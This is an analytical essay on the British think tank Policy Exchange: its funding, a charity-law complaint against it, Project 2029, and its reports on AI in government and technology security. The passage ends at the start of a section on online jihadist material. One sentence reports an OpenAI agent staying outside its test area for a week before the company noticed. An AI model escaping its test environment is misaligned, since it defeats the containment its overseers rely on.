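# Policy Exchange and centre-right British thinking on AI and security

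## What Policy Exchange is, who pays for it and how independent it is

Policy Exchange is a centre-right British think tank that researches public policy and tries to persuade governments to adopt its proposals. It is based in Westminster and employs about 25 people. Its reports cover most of what a government does, from policing and housing to the courts, schools and nuclear power. Artificial intelligence is a small part of its work. Of the ten reports it published between July and early September 2026, one was about AI, specifically students using it to cheat.

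Two Conservative MPs, Francis Maude and Archie Norman, founded Policy Exchange in April 2002 with Nick Boles, its first director, who later became an MP. Michael Gove, then a journalist and later a cabinet minister, was the first chairman, which is probably why some accounts, including Civil Society's *Charity Commission opens case into Policy Exchange* (2025), call him a co-founder. Endole's company-data page, *Policy Exchange Limited*, dates the company's incorporation slightly earlier, to October 2001.

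The founders were Conservative Party modernisers. Their party had lost two general elections in a row, and they thought it had to move beyond Thatcherism, the programme of free markets, privatisation and a smaller state that Margaret Thatcher pursued as prime minister in the 1980s. According to the sociologist Marcos González Hernando, who published a study of Policy Exchange in 2019, the think tank first worked on subjects the centre-right had neglected, such as education, health care and social policy, and became more prominent along with David Cameron, the party's leader from 2005. He writes that after the financial crisis of 2008 it backed spending cuts, and much of its thinking moved towards the economic right.

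Dean Godson has been director of Policy Exchange since 2013. He was chief leader writer of *The Daily Telegraph* before he joined in 2005 to run its research on security. He has sat in the House of Lords as a Conservative since 2021. One of his predecessors left to work for Boris Johnson, and another left to work for George Osborne, then chancellor.

Policy Exchange has clear ties to the Conservative Party, but it also works with people outside it. Its trustees include Lord Feldman, a former Conservative chairman, and Lord Bilimoria, who sits in the Lords without a party. Its *Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2024) lists speeches at its events by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and by John Healey and Wes Streeting, then Labour's spokesmen on defence and health. Before the 2024 election it also started two programmes, *The Future of the Right* and *The Future of the Left*, the second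 of which is led by the Labour peer Maurice Glasman. These links are evidence against calling Policy Exchange a Conservative front organisation, but they do not make it neutral. The charity register describes it as "market-oriented", and a think tank can court Labour ministers in order to win them over to centre-right ideas.

### Who pays

Policy Exchange had an income of £4,316,531 in the year to 30 September 2024, up from £3.35 million four years earlier. Donations made up £3.84 million of the 2024 total. These figures come from the *Policy Exchange Limited* entry at the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, and 2024 is the most recent year listed there. Policy Exchange does not publish a list of these donors.

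Instead of naming its donors, Policy Exchange publishes rules on funding. In its annual report, it says that it takes no commissions, raises money for projects according to its own research priorities, and makes editorial independence a precondition of any dealings with donors. The accounts allow a partial check on this, because they separate general donations from restricted ones, which donors gave for a stated purpose. In 2023–24 restricted donations came to £2.11 million, more than half of all donations, and paid for about half of the charity's research spending (£1.86 million of £3.74 million). Policy Exchange could have full editorial control over this research, but a donor with no say over a report's conclusions may still determine whether it is written by choosing whether to fund it.

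Policy Exchange tells prospective supporters that it accepts no government funding, which conflicts with the Charity Commission's register. The register shows £60,000 of income from government grants in the year to September 2023, but does not identify the grant-giver. The sum is about 1.5 per cent of that year's income, too little to call the think tank state-funded.

Groups that grade think tanks on openness have given Policy Exchange poor marks. Transparify, which receives money from the Open Society Foundations, called it "highly opaque" in 2016 and placed it among a handful of think tanks that refused even to identify their donors. Who Funds You?, a British rating project, gives it an E, the bottom grade. Policy Exchange does name some sponsors inside the reports they supported, including the European Climate Foundation, the Gates Foundation and, in a 2024 report on technology and security,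 the telecoms company BT. According to *Policy Exchange*, a profile by DeSmog, a website that investigates climate lobbying, the think tank's climate reports since 2016 have also credited input from BP, National Grid, SSE and other energy companies, though this may mean advice rather than money.

English law does not require charities to publish their donors' names, and there is a serious argument for keeping it that way. People who give to an unpopular cause may face harassment, boycotts or official disfavour if they are named, and may stop giving. The US Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in 2021, in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v Bonta*, when it struck down a Californian rule that made charities report their major donors to the state. Another argument is that readers can inspect evidence and reasoning whoever paid for them.

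Only Policy Exchange can check whether it follows its own rules. In 2017 the oil company ExxonMobil gave £30,000 to the think tank's fundraising arm in the United States. The news site openDemocracy later reported the gift in a story about the origins of new restrictions on protest. Policy Exchange has written repeatedly about climate protesters. There is no evidence that the gift changed that work, and it was less than one per cent of a year's income, but readers had an obvious interest in knowing about it. The case for donor privacy seems strongest for private individuals and much weaker for companies with business before the government.

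### What charity law allows

Policy Exchange has charitable status in English law because it educates the public. This status brings tax relief but limits political activity. A charity may campaign for a change in law or policy where this serves its charitable purpose, but it may not exist for a political purpose or support a party or candidate.

Under the Charity Commission's guidance on education, an educational charity must also present information "in a balanced way that encourages awareness of different points of view". Persuading people to adopt a controversial or political viewpoint does not count as education for the public benefit. Policy Exchange's constitution goes further, because its charitable objects include the "non-partisan advancement of education" and "objective research".

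It is not obvious how a think tank can follow these rules, because think tanks exist to recommend policies. A researcher who studies prisons for a year and concludes that ministers should build more of them has reached a political conclusion, even if the research was sound. The hard question is whether the research led to that conclusion or the researcher assumed it from the start.

### The complaint of October 2025

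On 29 October 2025 the Good Law Project, a campaigning group that brings legal cases, asked the regulator to act. Its *Complaint about misconduct and/or mismanagement by the Trustees of Policy Exchange Limited* (2025) begins by arguing that, because the charity's objects require non-partisan education and objective research, the trustees have no power to do anything partisan or unobjective. This step is sound, though limited, and the register confirms the wording of the objects.

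The letter then turns to three old cases. In *Bonar Law Memorial Trust v Inland Revenue Commissioners* (1933) the judge held that a body for political and economic education was not charitable, because all its governors were Conservatives and its teaching followed a right-wing ideology. *Re Hopkinson* (1949) concerned a bequest for education in the principles of the Labour Party, and *Re Bushnell* (1975) a bequest to teach the public about socialised medicine. The courts treated both as propaganda. These cases establish that politics presented as teaching is not charitable, but they are less help in classifying Policy Exchange. Each project was tied to one party or doctrine from the start, whereas Policy Exchange has a non-party peer on its board and a programme led by a Labour peer.

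The argument therefore rests mostly on what Policy Exchange has published. Good Law Project lists 18 publications, which it presents as dating from 2021 onwards, though the first appeared in August 2020. It also lists 36 public comments by senior figures. Many of the items concern transgender issues, and Good Law Project is a party to that argument because it calls itself a leading defender of rights in the field. Some of the examples are strong. A 2023 report on the National Health Service described transgender-inclusive policies as "a dressed-up form of 21st century misogyny", which is hard to read as balanced. A 2022 report on the culture wars used a survey to urge Labour, then in opposition, to avoid "unpopular cultural leftist policies", but left the "don't know" answers out of its results, which makes majorities look larger than they are.

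The group also relies on the way the charity measures its own success. In the annual report Policy Exchange defines impact as the extent to which its work influences policy change, and the examples it gives include new laws on disruptive protest, the cancellation of part of the HS2 railway and the ban on puberty blockers for children. Good Law Project calls these political victories and not educational results. It adds the praise for Thatcher at a year-long festival for her centenary, where Godson said that she "got it overwhelmingly right". (An odd place to arrive at, for a body whose founders wanted to get past her.)

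The group concludes from all this that the trustees have misapplied at least several hundred thousand pounds of charitable money. It asked for a statutory inquiry, the Commission's formal investigation, and for an order that the trustees repay the money it says they spent unlawfully. Its estimate relies on a mistaken figure for annual research spending. The letter gives £1.5–2 million, which matches either the restricted or the unrestricted column of the accounts alone, but the total was £3.74 million.

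Good Law Project claims too much when it writes that educational charities should address their reports to the wider public and "should not be telling politicians what to do". If that were the law, few charitable think tanks of any persuasion could continue to operate. The group's own model of good practice is a paper from the Institute for Government, whose readers are also largely ministers and officials. Policy Exchange's paper on the same subject, the blocking of Scotland's gender recognition bill, differs in arguing only one side. The complaint would be stronger if it rested on that alone. The group's campaign page, *Policy Exchange are breaching charity law*, also stretches the guidance by stating that educational charities have to be "uncontroversial". In the original letter, that word applies to the values a charity adopts, not to everything it publishes.

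### The regulator's response, and Project 2029

On 13 November 2025 the Charity Commission confirmed that it had opened a regulatory compliance case into Policy Exchange "to examine concerns raised about the charity's activities", according to Civil Society, a news service for the charity sector. Such a case is less serious than a statutory inquiry and is not a finding of wrongdoing. The Commission does not open these cases only into charities on the right. Civil Society's *Case opened into Amnesty charity as regulator contacts trustees* (2026) reports that the Commission opened one in July 2026 into the charitable arm of Amnesty International UK, after a briefing that accused several organisations, including gender-critical groups, of being anti-human rights.

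Policy Exchange does not appear to have answered the complaint in public. Civil Society asked it for comment but printed none, noting only that the think tank had complained a year earlier about the Commission's "snail's pace". The nearest thing to a defence is in its annual report, which the trustees signed four months before the complaint. Policy Exchange describes its research there as independent and evidence-based, and says every project goes through an internal approval process that weighs "independence, balance and impact". It also stresses that it works with politicians of all parties.

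The best guide to how the case may end is the Commission's earlier case on the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), an older free-market think tank that is also a charity. Good Law Project complained about the IEA in March 2024, and the Commission then opened a compliance case. In a statement quoted in The European Conservative's *Free Speech Under Threat as Regulator Targets Think Tank*, the Commission said it would examine how the trustees managed perceptions of political bias, of a lack of transparency about funding, and of "pre-determined policy positions". The magazine saw the affair as an attempt to close down a political opponent. The Commission closed the case in November 2025 after issuing guidance. Good Law Project's *Charities regulator opens case against Policy Exchange* (2025) calls that outcome inadequate and mentions possible legal proceedings against the Commission.

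Policy Exchange made its own position harder on 5 May 2026, two days before elections in England, Scotland and Wales, when it announced Project 2029, a programme to draw up a detailed plan for a "radical reforming Government". Until then, the natural guess would have been that it, too, would receive guidance. Good Law Project objected in a second letter, misdated 12 May 2025. Its *Complaint about misconduct and/or mismanagement by the Trustees of Policy Exchange Limited* (2026) quotes the announcement at length. Policy Exchange proposes to work out which laws a new government should repeal, which treaties it should leave and which public bodies it should abolish. It also asks in which key roles in government and the public sector "allies must be placed".

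Good Law Project considers the programme a copy of Project 2025, the plan that the Heritage Foundation, an American conservative think tank, wrote for a second Trump administration. The name does suggest this. Unlock Democracy (2026), which campaigns for constitutional reform, had used "Project 2029" as a label for a feared British version in a letter to a minister on 27 April, eight days before the launch. But 2029 is also the year by which Britain must hold its next general election, and Policy Exchange presents the plan as cross-party. Good Law Project's own article, *Rightwing think-tank launches plan to ‘reshape Britain’* (2026), quotes the promise of a roadmap for a reforming government "of any party".

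The way Policy Exchange framed the research matters more than the name. One of its questions is how the United Kingdom should "go about freeing itself from the European Convention on Human Rights". This assumes that the country should leave, which is the contested point. Asking why the country is "addicted" to low-skilled immigration also assumes a contested answer. The Commission had named pre-determined positions as a concern in the IEA case, and Policy Exchange put some on its website when it was already under examination. The line about placing allies is even harder to describe as education, whichever party were to use it.

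Good Law Project had heard nothing from the Commission since November and asked for an update within 28 days. As of December 2026, neither the Commission nor the group appears to have announced an outcome. In late August, Policy Exchange was still advertising Project 2029 on its homepage as "A Plan to Reshape Britain".

### *The Hijacking of British Islam*

Good Law Project also doubts the accuracy of Policy Exchange's research, but in its letter it mostly offers to supply details later. The best-known challenge to that accuracy is much older and concerns *The Hijacking of British Islam*, a report by the Islam scholar Denis MacEoin that Policy Exchange published in October 2007. The security unit that Godson then ran produced it. Muslim researchers had visited nearly a hundred mosques and Islamic centres across Britain. The report stated that they had found extremist literature, some of it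 preaching hatred of other faiths, at about a quarter of them.

*Newsnight*, the BBC's late-evening current affairs programme, had planned to broadcast the findings first but did not. Its editor, Peter Barron, later explained why on the BBC's website. Policy Exchange had given the programme receipts for the purchases, but when a reporter showed one to the centre named on it, the centre denied selling the book and said the receipt was not its own. Staff then checked the rest and found five of 25 suspicious. They looked as if they had been made on a home computer, some had errors in the mosques' names or addresses, and two from supposedly different mosques seemed to be in the same handwriting. On 12 December 2007 *Newsnight* broadcast its own investigation, which suggested that some of the receipts were forgeries and that some of the material came from bookshops unconnected to the mosques in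 the report.

Policy Exchange replied that the report never mentioned the receipts and that its findings did not depend on them. The first claim is true, but the second is less convincing. The dispute was over where the researchers had got the books and pamphlets, whose existence nobody questioned. The report had only the researchers' word for where they came from, and the receipts were the one outside check on it. If even a few were false, a reader had reason to doubt the researchers who handed them in, and so to wonder about the twenty that *Newsnight* had not challenged. However, five doubtful receipts do not show that the other mosques were free of such literature.

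The courts never decided whether the receipts were genuine. By August 2008 two of the institutions in the report were preparing legal action. One, the Al-Manaar Muslim Cultural Heritage Centre in west London, dropped its complaint after Policy Exchange published a clarification that stopped short of an apology. The other, the North London Central Mosque in Finsbury Park, sued for libel. In November 2009, in *North London Central Mosque Trust v Policy Exchange*, Mr Justice Eady struck out the claim, ruling that a charitable trust is not a legal person and cannot sue for libel in its own name.

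## Reforming the state with data and AI

Since 2012, writers at Policy Exchange have argued that government gains little from new technology unless it changes how it works. The technology they discuss has changed from large datasets to AI, but their criticism of Whitehall (the central departments and their officials) has stayed much the same. Policy Exchange writes about the subject only occasionally. Its *Technology Policy* page lists two publications since the end of 2020, one on semiconductors and one on AI.

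### Big data and the £33 billion

Chris Yiu ran Policy Exchange's work on digital government from 2011 to 2013. In *The Big Data Opportunity* (2012) he argued that departments should combine and analyse the very large datasets they already held, such as benefit, health and passport records. He estimated that this could save up to £33 billion a year. Computer Weekly's *Whitehall could save £33bn with big data analytics, says Policy Exchange* breaks this down into up to £22 billion from running departments more efficiently, up to £3 billion from reducing fraud and error, and £8 billion from collecting more of the tax owed.

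The two smaller sums are shares of known losses. Yiu cited Cabinet Office estimates that fraud and error cost the public sector about £31 billion a year, and hoped to recover a tenth of it. The tax authority put unpaid tax at about £35 billion, and his goal of collecting nearly a quarter of that was more ambitious. The £22 billion, two-thirds of the total, is based on the assumption that better analysis would let departments do the same work for much less money, and that ministers would then cut their budgets. Faster casework saves the Treasury money only if the government employs fewer officials or avoids hiring more.

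Yiu's practical proposal was a specialist "Data Force" in Whitehall to look for tax avoidance and benefit fraud, with a first-year target of £1 billion, only 3 per cent of the £33 billion headline figure. He also warned that the work raised civil liberties questions and that government lacked the skills for it. Out-Law's *Government digital drive should include procurement of 'big data' expertise* describes another Policy Exchange report, which recommended paying big-data contractors only by results, so that government need not invest heavily "on the promise of uncertain future benefits". Payment by results is sensible when the return is unknown, and that uncertainty is also a reason to be careful with the £33 billion figure.

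Francis Maude, the Policy Exchange co-founder and by then minister for the Cabinet Office, called Yiu's report "very timely". The Spectator was more doubtful, and headed its article *The Whitehall monster would kill any data revolution*. Later estimates suggest the doubts were fair. Dunn (2026), in *The silent coup*, cites claims that technology could save the state £37 billion or £45 billion. Prices rose by roughly 40 per cent between 2012 and 2025, so Yiu's £33 billion is worth about £46 billion in 2025 money. The estimates do not cover identical things, but after more than a decade of digital reform the available saving seems to be about as large as when Yiu wrote. Either government made few of these savings, or such figures mostly reflect the size of the state.

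### City data and civil service reform

Eddie Copeland, who later led Policy Exchange's technology work, applied the idea to cities. Councils, police forces and health services hold information about the same streets and often the same people, but rarely combine it. In *Big Data in the Big Apple* (2015) Copeland proposed that London copy New York, where a small team in the mayor's office analysed data from the city's agencies. He later recommended similar offices for other English city regions with elected mayors.

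New York's work on illegally divided flats shows how this works. The city received far more complaints than its inspectors could check, so analysts compared the addresses with records such as unpaid property taxes and past fires, and ranked the complaints by risk. After that, the share of visits on which inspectors found conditions bad enough to order people out rose from about 13 per cent to more than 70 per cent. Copeland's case is easier to check than Yiu's because it concerns a particular decision about which building to visit next, and the inspectors soon find out whether the prediction was right.

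Benjamin Barnard's *Government Reimagined* (May 2021) came out of a Policy Exchange commission on how government works and dealt more with the people who would have to use the data. It has much in common with the Declaration on Government Reform, which Boris Johnson, then prime minister, and Simon Case, then head of the civil service, signed in June 2021. Both favoured more recruitment from outside Whitehall, better training and better use of data. The documents are probably similar because they came from people who already agreed with each other. One month is too short for a report to have produced a government programme, and Michael Gove, the Cabinet Office minister and Policy Exchange's first chairman, had set out many of the same ideas in a lecture in 2020.

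### *Government in the Age of Superintelligence*

Policy Exchange published its most ambitious version of the argument, Ed de Minckwitz's *Government in the Age of Superintelligence*, in June 2025. De Minckwitz had been a politically appointed special adviser to David Cameron and Theresa May, then chief of staff to Oliver Dowden when Dowden was deputy prime minister. The foreword is by William Hague, a former Conservative leader who had made a similar argument with Tony Blair in a 2023 report for the Tony Blair Institute. Case, Dowden and the Labour MP Kanishka Narayan endorsed de Minckwitz's paper.

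City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department* sets out the proposals. A new Office for Superintelligence would give public bodies expert guidance and audit how prepared the government is for advanced technology. De Minckwitz modelled it on the Office for Budget Responsibility, the independent watchdog that forecasts the public finances. Every department would have an AI minister of state, a rank just below the cabinet, who would sit on a superintelligence council. The council would write rolling five-year and ten-year strategies. Senior officials would have to take AI training, and new programmes would prepare people for careers in advanced technology.

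"Superintelligence" usually means AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. De Minckwitz uses the word more loosely. In an article that launched the project, *Can AI do it better?*, he expected "superintelligent systems" within five to ten years that would analyse data, draft regulations, simulate policies and deal with citizens. Competent officials already do all of this, and AI has started to. According to Dunn, an act of parliament contains text that a language model wrote. De Minckwitz is describing a highly automated civil service, which would be a big change even without superintelligence in the usual sense.

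He argues that AI is advancing faster than institutions can adapt, and that Whitehall's structure holds them back. He therefore concludes that gradual reform will fail and that new bodies at the centre of government will do better.

AI is clearly changing faster than Whitehall. De Minckwitz points out that the civil service grew from 384,000 people in June 2016 to 514,000 in December 2024, while ministers kept saying that technology could do more of the work. He accepts that Brexit and Covid-19 explain much of the growth.

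His best evidence for why Whitehall is slow is his own experience in government. He found that new staff were easier to justify than new systems, because staff came out of day-to-day spending and systems needed capital. He also saw officials win promotion for the number of people they managed. Both incentives are believable and would explain a good deal. But they come from the rules on budgets and promotion, which none of the proposals in City AM's account would change, so an AI minister at the Home Office would have just as much trouble getting money for a new computer system.

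The claim that gradual reform fails is weaker. De Minckwitz built on the work of Matt Clifford, an adviser to Downing Street who wrote the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, endorsed the plan in January 2025, and departments began carrying it out within the existing structure. The Spectator column *Is Keir Starmer prepared for the AI-pocalypse?* (2026) reported that an audit a year later found they had delivered 75 per cent of the proposals, and called this a rare level of success in Whitehall. The audit suggests that Whitehall can carry out an AI plan without being rebuilt first, but it does not prove that services improved, because delivering a proposal may only mean setting up a fund or publishing a strategy.

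De Minckwitz wanted a much larger change. His article suggested that a civil service of 250,000 in 2030 could deliver far more than one twice that size, which would mean removing about 264,000 posts in five years. The only measured saving he cites comes from a study which found that today's AI tools could save more than 8 million hours a year at the tax authority and the Department for Work and Pensions. A full-time official works roughly 1,600 hours a year, so this is equivalent to about 5,000 posts, or 2 per cent of the reduction he had in mind. Other departments would add to that, and he argues that the savings would multiply once departments connected their data. But the total would have to be about fifty times the measured saving to reach his target, a gap similar to the one behind Yiu's £22 billion figure.

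Whether new central bodies do better depends a great deal on what they can do. The best example in de Minckwitz's favour is the AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as a taskforce under Rishi Sunak and tests powerful AI models before their release. Cavanaugh and Singer write in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (2026) that it was the only body outside the United States to get early access to the AI company Anthropic's Mythos models. The government had modelled the original taskforce on the one that bought Covid-19 vaccines. In *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, Coleman and Lawrence attribute the vaccine taskforce's success to measurable aims, powers across several departments, a protected budget and permission to take risks. A council of middle-ranking ministers or an office that advises and audits would have few of these advantages.

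### Auditing readiness for AI

The OBR can do its job because people agree on what it measures. Borrowing and debt have official definitions, the chancellor sets targets in the same terms, and after a year or two the actual figures show how wrong the forecasts were. There is no agreed measure of readiness for AI. An office could count the officials it had trained, the hours software had saved or the services available online, and all of these could go up while people waited just as long for a decision on their benefits.

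The comparison works better for auditing than for forecasting. The people who audited Clifford's plan needed only a list of promises to check, and de Minckwitz's five-year plans could supply one. But ministers on the council would then set the test for their own departments, and would have good reason to promise little. A closer model is the National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament. It judges value for money without relying on a single measure, and in 2024 it reported on the use of AI in government. If it can do this work, the case for a separate office is much weaker.

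Ten-year plans are also an odd remedy for institutions that cannot keep up with change. If superintelligent systems arrive in five to ten years, the second half of each plan will cover a world that planners cannot describe. Regular revision would help. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is more modest and gives policymakers several possible futures to plan for.

The new office would have overlapped less with the AI Security Institute than its name suggests, since the institute tests AI models and the office would have examined departments. It had more in common with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which already contained a digital centre of government to drive "the technological transformation of the state". Labour also already had a minister for AI and digital government, Feryal Clark. *Minister Feryal Clark impatient to get AI working in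 government* (Horton, 2024) reported on her just over six months before de Minckwitz's proposals. The best answer to the charge of duplication is that a department cannot credibly audit itself, but that justifies only an independent auditor, not a council and new ministers as well.

### Falling behind and losing control

De Minckwitz stresses that Britain "risks falling behind both economically and geopolitically". Neither Policy Exchange's summary of the report nor City AM's account mentions the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI. His own article comes closest by listing "ethical oversight of algorithms" among the skills civil servants will need.

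This might be enough for a plan to automate casework, but it leaves a serious gap in a plan for superintelligence, because many people who take that prospect seriously are worried about what is missing here. In June 2026 the defence think tank RUSI published a commentary in which a former defence secretary argued for banning superintelligence. The following month, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 125 British lawmakers wanted the government to recognise superintelligence as a security threat. Fortune also reported that an OpenAI agent had been outside its test area for a week before the company realised. A government that took such cases seriously would want its auditors to check whether a department could switch off an AI system and keep working.

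De Minckwitz wrote that the countries quickest to build AI into their state machinery "will leap ahead", but doing so also makes government dependent on access to the models. In June 2026 the United States put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and British users lost access for three weeks. Coleman and Lawrence note that the AI Security Institute was among them. If a department had halved its staff and handed most of its casework to those models, the remaining staff would have faced a three-week backlog.

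### What Labour did

Narayan, who had endorsed the report as a backbencher, became a junior minister for AI and online safety under Starmer. In July 2026 Andy Burnham replaced Starmer and asked Narayan to attend cabinet. No AI minister had done so before, according to *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (Stanciuc, 2026). Burnham also abolished the technology department and gave most of its work to a larger business department.

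Days later Burnham set up an AI Taskforce in his office. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) gives it the job of directing the government's AI strategy and helping public bodies adopt the technology. Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, chairs it and reports directly to the prime minister. Responsibility for the AI Security Institute also moved to Burnham's office. In August, Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) identified Ollie Ilott, one of the institute's founding directors, as the official in charge of the taskforce.

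AI policy has arguably moved to the centre of government, as de Minckwitz wanted, but the government does not appear to have adopted any of his main proposals as he made them. It has one AI minister at the cabinet table instead of one in each department, and no Office for Superintelligence or superintelligence council. The taskforce also differs from an independent watchdog like the OBR. Burnham, like Sunak, took the vaccine team as his model, so the taskforce exists to get things done and answers to the prime minister, whose record a watchdog would check.

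On data, though, Burnham moved away from de Minckwitz's vision, in which health records would feed straight into benefit decisions and benefit officials would check tax and immigration data automatically. A single digital identity would make it easier to match those records. Starmer had already dropped plans to make digital ID compulsory, and Burnham scrapped the scheme entirely (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*).

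De Minckwitz moved to ServiceNow, a software company with many public-sector customers, as director of public policy. He has since contributed a chapter called "The state must get its own AI house in order" to a British Chambers of Commerce collection, for which Narayan wrote a foreword. According to the collection's introduction, he argues that government should transform its own systems and act as a proving ground for AI, instead of just encouraging businesses to adopt it. He held much the same view before he joined ServiceNow, and there is no sign that the company had any part in the 2025 report, but it now stands to gain if ministers take his advice.

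### AI and the value of a degree

In August 2026 Policy Exchange published *Evidence of Learning Through Assessment*, on how universities should assess students and what a degree is worth now that AI can do much of the work. The worry in universities is that students use technology too much, the opposite of Yiu and de Minckwitz's complaint about officials. Employers rely on a degree as evidence of what a graduate can do, and an essay written at home is poor evidence if a chatbot could have produced it. Supervised exams are harder to cheat in, but they are worse at testing the long research and redrafting that coursework is meant to teach. Software that claims to detect AI writing is a risky substitute because it sometimes flags work that students wrote entirely themselves.

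## Technology as a question of national security and public order

Policy Exchange's security researchers, unlike its writers on Whitehall, are less interested in what government could do with technology than in who controls it and who might misuse it. They use "security" to cover both rivalry between states, mainly with China, and extremism and crime inside Britain. They want government to counter rival states mostly by helping companies build things, and to counter extremists by restricting what companies carry and, in some cases, what people read.

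### Critical National Capabilities

Halem and Solarz Hendriks (2024), in *From the Telegraph to the Cloud*, make the fullest case about rivalry between states. They focus on what they call Critical National Capabilities, which combine essential national infrastructure with advanced technology. The six they name are AI, quantum technology, engineering biology (redesigning organisms to make useful products), advanced telecommunications, semiconductors and space. A telephone network counts even if much of its equipment is old, because newer technologies have to run on it.

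They argue that Britain and its allies face decades of competition with China and Russia, mostly short of war. Technology will do much to decide the outcome, as it did in the Cold War, when the Soviet economy could not keep up with Western weapons. But the technology now costs more than any government can pay alone, so private companies have to supply most of the money. They think the state should steer that investment towards strategic ends and adopt a policy of cost imposition, which means making a rival spend more to compete than the state itself spends.

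The historical model is the British nuclear deterrent. Britain worked with the United States from 1958 and got American delivery systems for much less money, while France insisted on owning its weapons outright. Halem and Solarz Hendriks describe the options as ownership, collaboration and access, and they think a country of Britain's size needs partners. They also warn that Britain could become "hostage" to an ally that surged ahead. Britain's temporary loss of Anthropic's models in 2026 supports that warning.

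Cost imposition is the weaker part of the theory. The paper explains clearly how China could use it: a Chinese lead in one field might push the West into spending billions to catch up, with little strategic purpose. It is much vaguer about how Britain could impose costs on China. Its examples, secure communications and better cyber defence, mainly limit the damage to Britain. A country with a fraction of China's budget cannot win a spending contest alone, so the idea makes sense for Britain only within an alliance, and the paper criticises Britain's allies for mostly failing to grasp it.

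### AI in Britain, America, Europe and China

AI takes up about five pages of the report. Halem and Solarz Hendriks rank the United States first in every category, with $73.4 billion of private investment in 2021, more than three times China's. They see a weakness in the disagreement between the Pentagon and companies such as Google over what AI is for. China, in their account, treats AI as a route to world power, makes no real distinction between civilian and military research, and has a vast surveillance system to supply data. The European Union has relied on regulation, which they expect to cause stagnation.

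Britain has good research and a good market for start-ups, but the report says it has too few people to generate the data AI needs and too little investment from abroad. Yet by the report's own figures, more than half of investment in British AI already comes from overseas, so the problem must be that total investment is too low. The report also states that the EU had no AI start-up worth a billion dollars, although investors had valued the French company Mistral at nearly €6 billion two months before publication.

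The authors thought that China's progress in AI, basic chips and telecommunications could give it "an unmistakable advantage by the end of the decade". In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to compare downloadable models with the best publicly available closed ones. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The authors were therefore right that America led and that China was a close competitor. But they were too confident in describing American controls on chip exports as "kneecapping" Chinese AI, because a three-month gap is small, even if it might have been smaller still without the controls.

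They also expected China to gain influence by selling AI surveillance systems to authoritarian governments. Downloadable Chinese models spread more widely than those systems and give Beijing a different kind of leverage. A British company can keep running a Chinese model it has downloaded whatever Beijing decides, whereas it can lose access to a closed American model overnight. But it may have no good way to find out whether the Chinese model has hidden flaws.

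The funding argument is stronger. On the launch page, Halem and Solarz Hendriks call for "new models for attracting private finance" because public spending will not be enough. The government's Sovereign AI fund, which began backing British AI companies in 2026, has about £500 million, less than 1 per cent of the private money that, by the report's figure, went into American AI in 2021 alone. It is less clear whether the state can steer private investors. A fund of this size can help a start-up through its early years, but a company that needs billions for computing power will still go wherever it can raise the money.

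### The recommendations and BT's money

The report ends with 17 recommendations. To improve resilience, Halem and Solarz Hendriks want more suppliers for essential infrastructure and a new national plan that draws on lessons from Ukraine, which moved government data to cloud servers abroad during the war. They would also extend export controls beyond weapons and dual-use goods to restrict what British researchers and companies share with China and Russia. Britain would design the rules early but wait for its allies before applying them. These restrictions could hurt Britain, since Halem and Solarz Hendriks consider open, well-connected research one of the country's main strengths.

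They propose a small forecasting team in central government to practise "net assessment", the long-term comparison of rivals' strengths and weaknesses. It would use secret intelligence, which the government's existing science forecasters mostly don't use, and cost a few million pounds over three years. This is probably the best of the proposals, because it is cheap and ministers could close the team if it produced nothing useful. Abroad, they want Britain to work mainly through the G7, deploy new telecommunications first with Australia and Canada, and speed up the technology-sharing part of AUKUS, Britain's defence pact with Australia and the United States.

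Only one of the 17 headings mentions AI, while four mention telecommunications. BT, the UK's largest telecoms company, paid for the project. The paper calls BT the only telecommunications "national champion" in the Western world, which is surprising because the German and French states own large stakes in Deutsche Telekom and Orange. It stresses that BT needs stable revenue to keep investing, and recommends that the government explore lighter taxes on telecoms companies.

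None of this proves that BT influenced the conclusions. Policy Exchange disclosed the money on the report's third page and says it keeps full editorial control. There was also a case for including telecommunications regardless of who paid, since the government's 2023 science and technology framework had already named five of the six technologies, all except space. The tax proposal calls for the most caution. The report does not estimate its cost or explain why a pound of tax relief for BT would do more for security than a pound spent on chips or AI. An author with no sponsor might have left the same gap, but it is awkward here because BT would benefit from the proposal.

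### Huawei and space

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, is the clearest British example of the problem that Halem and Solarz Hendriks describe. In July 2020 the government told operators to remove its equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Halem and Solarz Hendriks fear that Chinese hardware across many countries, linked to AI and central data storage in China, would make Beijing's spying and subversion far more effective. They add that countries that want to avoid Huawei have few Western suppliers to choose from. This strengthens the case for paying to create alternatives, because bans are expensive without them. BT had estimated that an earlier, milder limit on Huawei would cost £500 million.

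According to Policy Exchange's *Space and Technology Policy*, the think tank launched the first Space Policy Unit at any British think tank in April 2019, with the US Secretary of the Air Force and the British science minister. Gabriel Elefteriu led the programme, which complained that Britain had a permanent seat on the UN Security Council and one of the world's larger economies, but few satellites or other space systems of its own. Elefteriu had also written a 2018 paper urging Britain to adopt net assessment, which the 2024 report cites on cost imposition. The same interest in long-term rivalry led Policy Exchange to argue for a British "tilt" towards the Indo-Pacific.

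### Counting jihadist material online

In September 2017, days after a bomb on a London underground train, Policy Exchange published *The New Netwar* (Frampton, Fisher and Prucha, 2017), which argued that Islamic State (ISIS) was losing its territory but not its presence online. Martyn Frampton is a historian. Ali Fisher and Nico Prucha, who wrote the part about data, worked for Human Cognition, which sold access to BlackLight, the database they used.

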